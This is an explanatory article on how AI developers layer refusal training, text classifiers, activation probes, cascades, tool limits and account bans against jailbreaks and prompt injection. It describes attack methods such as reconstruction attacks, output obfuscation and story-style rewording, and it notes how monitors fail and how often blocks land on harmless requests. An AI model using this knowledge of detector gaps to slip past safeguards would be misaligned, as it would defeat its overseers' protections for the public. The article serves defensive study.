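# Combining detectors with refusal training and other defences in AI systems

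## What detectors, refusal training and other defences each do

Companies that offer large language models to the public expect some users to ask for help with weapons, fraud or hacking, so they use several defences at once. They train the model to refuse such requests. They run detectors, which score a request, an answer, an agent's action or the model's internal activity for harm or attack. They also limit what the model may do with tools and act against accounts that repeatedly seek such help. Together, the defences in and around a deployed model form its stack, and each defence is a layer.

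These combined defences mostly deal with two kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the person typing the prompt. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to start again for each question.

Prompt injection targets agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. The user's own request is harmless, so a detector that checks only the request misses the attack.

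OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, suggests why developers do not rely on training alone. Testers with doctorates in relevant fields used challenging prompts to try to extract dangerous biological information, and the trained model stayed within policy 92.1% of the time. The other layers of defence had to handle the remaining 7.9%.

### Refusal training and safe completions

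Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of good responses to harmful requests, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model applies this training as it answers, with access to the whole conversation, and the defence adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

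A model that has learned to judge requests can go wrong when someone rewords one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When a request for technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance was phrased as a dry engineering exercise, the model answered in full. It refused outright when an opening made the purpose plainer, although both versions sought the same information.

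Their remedy is the safe completion, an answer trained to be as helpful as safety allows. The model learns to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores the safety of the response (*s*) and another its helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

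*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous request scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a lawful route to the user's goal is just as safe and might score 0.5 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.5. Training therefore favours this third response.

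To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers found them about equally safe (0.90 for safe completions, 0.87 for refusals), but preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. Failures also became milder. Among unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, though these two models differ in much besides their safety training. In the controlled pair, however, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims for constructive answers, but does so by steering the model's responses during use, without changing which requests it refuses.

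Training can make a model much harder to jailbreak, but the improvement usually has to wait for a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a fixed set of attacks on the model without its surrounding safeguards. Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe biological requests, compared with 10.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had the attack prompts built to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an attacking program that had supplied none of Astra's training data. The stricter training slightly raised the share of harmless biology requests that were wrongly refused, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

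Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets a model that still refuses, but can then remove the refusals with further training.

### Detectors

A detector checks requests, answers or both for harmful content, without changing the model. If it checks requests, it can block a harmful one before the model does any computation on it, but it can only predict what the answer would contain. Checking answers lets it classify the harmful content directly, but the developer must either delay the text or risk some of it reaching the user before it is flagged. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, which helps when neither looks harmful on its own.

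Many text detectors are guard models, which are separate language models trained to label text safe or unsafe. An activation probe is much smaller. It uses the protected model's activations, the internal values that the model already computes as it processes and generates text, so it adds little computation. A probe is also specific to the model it protects. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the activation patterns differ.

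A detector usually outputs a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system treats a case as suspicious. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive among 100,000 harmless ones. At a low threshold, the detector flags 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 of the harmless ones. Recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 1%, but only about one flag in twelve is correct. At a higher threshold, it might flag 70 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Recall drops to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%, and about two flags in five are correct.

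For GPT-5, OpenAI chose to favour recall. The detector that picks out conversations about biology had a recall of 96.0%, and 73.7% of its flags were correct. A second detector, which takes more compute, then separates dangerous biology from the rest. On a deliberately hard test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, its recall was 83.8%, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags depends on how much harmful material a test contains, so the shares reported here would not carry over to ordinary traffic, where such material is far rarer.

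False positives in any layer contribute to over-refusal, in which harmless requests go unanswered. From outside the system, it can be hard to tell which layer refused a request. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, examines refusals by the model separately from refusals by the interface customers use to reach it.

A detector's access to data matters as much as its accuracy. A user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Catching this requires records that some business customers do not allow the developer to keep. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a tool that addresses this by looking for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

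### Limits on tools and action against accounts

Limits on tools and permissions restrict what an agent can do, whatever it has read. In GPT-5, browsing switches to stored copies of web pages once the model has called a connector, which links it to a private source such as the user's email. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but it can no longer use live browsing to send private data out. This defence does not depend on recognising an attack, but it makes the model less useful even when nobody is attacking.

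Such limits remain useful even as models get better at resisting injection. The testing firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra, and OpenAI estimates a success rate of 8.5% when the attacker has 15 attempts at each scenario. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%, but 8.5% is still high for an agent with access to a bank account.

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to ask the user before acting. In adversarial workplace tasks, it reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The agent receives this policy as written instructions, so it works only to the extent that the model follows them, whereas the rule on stored pages applies whatever the model does.

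Action against accounts comes after the other defences. When an account collects enough flags, the AI developer can review its history, block more of its requests, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI's *safety checks*, a guide for customers who build on its models, says the company can block a single end user by an identifier that the customer supplies. The block works only if the customer also stops that person from opening a new account, and the customer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

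Account bans work against threats that take time to carry out. In its case for GPT-5, OpenAI assumed that causing severe biological harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning, long enough for flags to build up. Bans do little to prevent harm that requires only one answer from the model. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in the Astra card, because researchers who defend against attacks can look much like attackers.

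| Defence | When it acts | Cost | Speed of updating | Context it sees | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and safe completions | As the model answers | Very low in use | Slow, usually a new model | The current conversation | Anyone able to retrain the weights |
| Detectors of text | Before, during or after the answer | From little to that of running a second model | Fast | Whatever the developer supplies | Whoever runs the system |
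| Activation probes | As the model reads and writes | Very low | Fast, but each new model needs its own | The model's internal processing | Whoever runs the system |
| Limits on tools | Before an action takes effect | Little computing, some lost usefulness | Fast | Little or none needed | Whoever configures the agent |
| Action against accounts | After repeated flags | Staff time for reviews | Fast | The account's history | The developer; users can evade it with new accounts |

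### Defence in depth

Engineers have long relied on several imperfect protections at once, a practice called defence in depth, after a military term. Fire protection in nuclear power stations is a standard example. Operators try to prevent fires, prepare to put out any that start, and make sure they can still shut the reactor down safely if there is a fire. AI companies have adopted the term. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies it to the whole life of a model, from sandboxes during research to blocking and monitoring after release.

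Layered defences are usually pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from James Reason of the University of Manchester, who studied accidents in complex organisations. Each slice is a barrier with holes where it fails, and harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, which describes the model in a medical setting, has the holes opening and closing at random and emphasises chance over deliberate action. That fits hospitals better than it fits language models, because an attacker who can send thousands of prompts searches for a place where the holes already line up. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs this search to defeat the particular defence in place.

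Combining defences reduces risk much more when they fail in different cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with arithmetic. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, independently of one another, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the risk is 0.1, ten times worse than with a single technique that fails with probability 0.01. Real combinations fall between these extremes, and their failure correlation is the degree to which their layers miss the same cases more often than chance would predict.

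Dung and Mai apply this condition to seven techniques for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. They check each technique against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three cheap techniques share almost all of their failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer proved about as hard as producing one. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations, complement each other much better. They still share one weakness, which is that a model may carry its training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

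These are reasoned judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. For one technique, iterated amplification, their summary table contradicts their text on whether deception and collusion are a threat. They also leave out monitoring, so they don't assess detectors. Their method still applies to detectors, since we can ask under which conditions each layer fails and whether the next layer fails there too. For example, a guard model trained on the same examples as the refusal training could easily miss the same reworded requests.

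OpenAI trains Astra's responses to biological requests separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", as the Astra card puts it, so that the two are less likely to fail together. Separate training removes one common cause of failure but can leave others. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a single taxonomy of biological threats both to train the model and to build its detectors, so both could miss a danger that the taxonomy left out. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5's safeguards, it found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals but produced output that the monitor flagged. It also found one that evaded every layer, and OpenAI began working on a fix.

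### Three places for detection in a stack

The simplest way to make detection central to a stack of defences is to use the detector as a gate around the model. In GPT-5's biological safeguards, for example, detectors scan user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer, and block anything they classify as unsafe. A gate is easy to test on its own and to replace, but each false positive directly denies a user an answer they legitimately wanted.

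A detector can also control which other defence is used. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk in cybersecurity. Those accounts lose most of the dual-use help (help with both legitimate and harmful uses) that other users get. A detector might instead route a flagged request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. Because a false alarm then leads to a more guarded answer and seldom cuts off the whole service, the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging. The result still depends on how well the triggered defence works, and cases the detector misses don't get the stricter treatment.

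In the remaining design, the model itself provides the signal. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude assess each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude judges whether the request was harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. The check takes little extra compute because the system still holds the processed conversation in memory. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures measure agreement with another detector, so they don't reflect harm that both missed. Because the model assesses its own conversation, a prompt that misleads it when it answers may also mislead it when it judges. Even so, the paper reports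 that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

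## Arranging several detectors: what each one reads and in what order they run

A stack usually contains several detectors, and its developer has to decide what each one reads and which runs first. Anthropic has published details of several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can see what each decision changed. The system protects Claude against universal jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

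### Training detectors from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. It is named after its "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the detectors should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the detectors would block many more harmless questions that sound similar to forbidden ones.

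The developer uses the rules to generate training data. A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests that fall under each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples and add known styles of jailbreak, and another model writes new attacks. Sharma and colleagues also included harmless requests collected from contractors to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

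The first version used two detectors, both language models trained on this data. The input classifier read the request before Claude answered. The output classifier read only the answer, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read the text as Claude produced it.

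Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. A programming error explained the one report that seemed to succeed: it let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team trained an improved pair of classifiers.

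Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the project, reports that the improved pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks kept out of training from 86% to 4.4%. The pair raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the request

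Two detectors that each read only one side of a conversation can both miss harm that is recognisable only when the two sides are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and the model puts them together only as it answers, so the input classifier has no complete request to detect. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only alongside the request, and an output classifier that reads the answer alone finds nothing wrong with it.

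Disguises of this kind also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. These disguises are therefore less useful to an attacker who needs accurate instructions. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's competence less.

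Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks the answer in the context of that request, in batches of tokens, as the model generates it. It needed no special training, since the existing input classifier worked well when given both the request and the answer.

To compare the two arrangements, Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack them, using eight target questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, so the rate roughly halved. Four attacks on the old pair worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all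 eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

Some of this improvement may have come from the detector's size. The exchange classifier used the larger model to read both questions and answers, while the old pair used a smaller model for the answers. This meant the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive detector

Most traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes money. A cascade uses a cheap detector on everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the cost as

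*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of running each stage on one case and *f* is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. The formula ignores harmful cases because they are such a small part of real traffic.

In the cascade for Constitutional Classifiers++, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so passing on fewer cases would save little. Reducing the total by much would require a first stage that uses far less compute.

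The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from the newer second-stage model, which used three times less compute by itself, rather than from the cascade.

A flag from the first stage only leads to another check, so the stage can use a threshold low enough to catch nearly every known attack, even though a small model at that setting makes many mistakes. Anthropic's summary compares a flag to passing a customer on to a manager. Of 100,000 exchanges in ordinary traffic, the first stage would pass on about 10,000, and the whole system would refuse about 36. If the first stage acted alone at the same threshold, it would refuse all 10,000.

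False positives accumulate when every stage can block a request by itself. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, with a very fast text filter near the front. In their test, the filter blocked 96.5% of attacks but also 13% of harmless prompts. A later stage, tested separately, blocked 5.5% of harmless prompts. Together, the two stages would block at least 13% of harmless prompts, and nearly 18% if their mistakes were independent.

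A cascade has the opposite weakness, because the second stage never reads a harmful exchange that the first stage scores as safe. Cunningham and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that an attacker may find it easier to fool the small detector than the large one. In the same study, they found that a cascade could slightly outperform its best detector on a fixed set of test cases. This is probably because the two detectors made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many harmless cases that the second would have wrongly flagged. Attackers who search for gaps in the first stage could undo that gain.

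In the bounty programme, the cascade held up about as well as the exchange classifier, with testers finding 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for this version. The bounty results therefore understate what stronger attackers can do.

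### Training a probe to judge text as it appears

The much cheaper first stage turned out to be a linear probe, a simple kind of activation probe. At each token, it multiplies the activations from every layer of Claude's network by learned weights, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ is the activations at token *t*, *w* is the weights and *b* is the constant. The score *z*ₜ is called a logit, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88% and −2 means about 12%.

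Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score every token as it appears. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of harm.

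Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first smoothed the scores by averaging each one with the 15 before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Smoothing makes a single odd token much less likely to set off an alarm, but a run of suspicious tokens still sets one off. In live use, the system instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number.

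The other change was to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Their softmax-weighted loss gives most weight to the places where the probe's score is highest:

*L* = Σₜ *v*ₜ × ℓₜ, with *v*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The penalty ℓₜ is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability at token *t*. The weights *v*ₜ add up to 1 across the exchange. A small value of the setting τ puts almost all the weight on the highest score, and a large value spreads it evenly. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

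If an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 2 at three points, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. If the exchange is harmful, the two low scores add almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can learn to treat a harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the penalty comes from the false alarm at the third point. This matches live use, where one high score can interrupt an answer.

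On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It did better than the small classifier from the first stage of the earlier cascade and nearly as well as the larger one from the second stage. Removing either change to the training made the results worse, as did reading fewer layers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

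Model updates can make a probe outdated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that developers often change deployed models, for example by compressing the weights or fine-tuning a small part of them. A text classifier can still read the same kind of text after such a change, but the developer has to check that the activations still mean what they did when the probe was trained.

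### Combining the probe with a text classifier

When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of the probe and the larger text classifier, far fewer attacks got through than with either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only a little, although that pair takes more compute to run. The probe and the larger text classifier ranked the recorded attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, so an attack that one scored too low was more likely to get a high score from the other.

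All three detectors were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. Both text classifiers process the words with a separate, smaller model, whereas the probe uses the processing that Claude has already done. Anthropic likens the probe's signal to "Claude's gut intuitions" and argues that attackers will find internal activations harder to manipulate than answers.

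Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, give a reason to be careful with that explanation. They trained detectors to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some detectors used the model's processing from the original conversation, while others used the same model's processing of an altered copy, such as the same text packed into a single message.

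Detectors that used the model's original processing beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC (the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one). Most of the useful information was still available when the model reread the conversation in another form. The original processing helped more when rewording the input changed what the model did.

These experiments didn't involve weapons or jailbreaks, so they don't directly test Anthropic's probe. They do suggest that the probe may add so much mainly because it draws on a different, larger model than the text classifier, and less because it detects an internal reaction that isn't in the text. Either way, the practical advantage for a developer is the same, since the model has already done the processing and a second reading would take extra compute.

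In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, a 31% probability of harm. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.20, or 77%. The classifier can outweigh a slightly positive probe score, but it needs a strongly negative score to outweigh a high one.

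The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the text classifier. Because the probe itself needs almost no computing, the whole system uses about 5.5% of the computing needed to run the text classifier on all traffic, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. This accounts for the eightfold reduction reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

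Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, a trial in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic alongside the live service.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
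|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the counts of vulnerabilities are too small to rank the three later systems. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the 198,000 attempts on the final version, so finding only one is weak evidence that it is stronger. There is better evidence that all three improve on the old pair. Across the three, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, while the old pair's rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is still rough, because Anthropic replaced half the target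 questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the rebuilt version of the old pair in the table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade it replaced, so its main advantage over that cascade is that it uses less compute.

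### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar arrangement for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that, unlike Anthropic's exchange classifiers, read only what the user sends. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Detection is difficult because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a request to defend one.

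Long prompts caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that often ran to more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the long attacks, because a few harmful lines barely affected the average. Using the highest score instead caused false alarms, since a very long prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

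The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Anthropic's smoothing follows much the same logic. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long prompts. It was about as accurate but cost 22 times as much to train.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score falls below the lower one, and flags it immediately if the score is above the upper one. It sends only requests with scores in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision. Anthropic's system runs a second check on every high score, whereas Google's saves computation by skipping that check when the probe's score is extreme. The drawback is that Google's system acts on false alarms above the upper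 threshold without checking them first.

At its most accurate setting, the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash. Another setting cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request and still had a lower measured error than Flash alone. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it favours detectors that raise few false alarms. The margins of error are wide enough that the ranking of the systems is uncertain.

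Disguised requests remained a serious problem. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's bounty results look much better, but they come from a system that also reads the answers, and they cover weapons questions, where the line between harmful and harmless is easier to draw.

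### Detectors for long sessions with agents

An agent can work for hours on one task, and a session may contain a single harmful step among hundreds of ordinary ones. One label for the whole session gives a detector little information about where the harm is. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and label each one separately. This produced more than a million labelled chunks.

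Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI used these to train the Iris Cyber Probe, which protects the company's model Beam. They kept a version of Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss, but applied it within each chunk. The probe has a small memory that carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the same command can get different scores depending on what came before it.

With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions. Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. For whole sessions, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was therefore in locating the harm within a session, which matters if the system needs to intervene at the right moment. The probe had also been trained on labels from the same process that labelled the test data, while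 Kimi K3 had only written instructions.

The comparison of training methods points the same way. Probes trained on chunk labels were much better at picking out harmful chunks, but those trained on one label per session were slightly better at recognising sessions that contained harm. A developer who only wants to choose accounts for review may not need the chunk labels. The text models also did better than the probe on short, isolated requests when the false positive rate had to be low, so the probe isn't better for every kind of traffic.

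Alfano and colleagues also measured how much a probe that needs almost no extra computation slows a working service. Their system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's hardware, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four running the model.

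Where there is time to investigate, a developer can add more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic for signs that its models are misbehaving. Activation probes run first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. A user in a live conversation could not wait for all these stages before seeing the next word of an answer, so the slower checks have to run later.

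## What the system does when a detector fires

A detector protects people only if the system acts on its score. Choosing the action is hard because almost all flags on ordinary traffic are false positives, even when the detector is good.

Take a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, and assume that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful. Ten million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of these 5,095 flags are right, or just under 2%. If *b* is the share of traffic that is harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

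*P* = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Better recall would barely help, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still be right in only 2% of its flags. For half of its flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a fiftieth of its starting value. A system that banned the account behind every flag would ban about 53 honest users for each attacker.

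False alarms are more disruptive for agents because they take many steps on one task. If a detector with the same 0.05% false positive rate checks each of 300 harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰, or 14%. OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before that model's release, that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. It mentioned long agent tasks in particular, and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

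### Blocking an answer or pausing it

The simplest response is to block the answer. A wrongly flagged user then gets no answer, or only part of one if it had already begun. A blocked attacker can reword the request and try again.

Some developers make those further attempts cost money. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, customers pay for requests that the biology classifiers stop before the model has written anything. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Wrongly flagged users also pay, but the company applies the rule only in categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

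OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much blocking can matter. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against it, the attack succeeded on none.

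That last figure applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expects to find more. While working, its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which an ordinary attacker cannot see.

A less disruptive option than blocking an answer immediately is to hold it back while a second, more careful check determines whether to block it. In the example above, suppose the second check confirms 90% of the harmful cases it receives and clears 95% of the false alarms. About 5,000 honest users then have to wait, but only 250 lose their answers. The system blocks about 86 of the 100 harmful exchanges, down from 95 without the second check, and about one in four blocked exchanges is harmful.

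OpenAI introduced such a pause with two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, for higher-risk uses. Activation classifiers monitor the model as it writes. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check evaluates the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text after only a short delay.

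A two-tier monitor covers all conversations with the GPT-5.6 models. In the first tier, fast classifiers decide only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Sol and Terra each have both activation classifiers and text classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the second tier. There, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, trained to classify answers within a taxonomy of threats, blocks those that the taxonomy treats as high-risk. A student who asks about viruses may therefore trigger the first tier many times without noticing.

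OpenAI measured the recall of the two tiers together on a deliberately difficult set of cases:

| Field | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

In biology, the overall figure is five points above the figure for answers alone. In cybersecurity, the gap is less than one point, so reading the request as well seems to add little there. The test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic with invented ones, and recall on ordinary misuse could be higher or lower. OpenAI doesn't report false positive rates with these figures, so outsiders can't work out what share of its flags are right.

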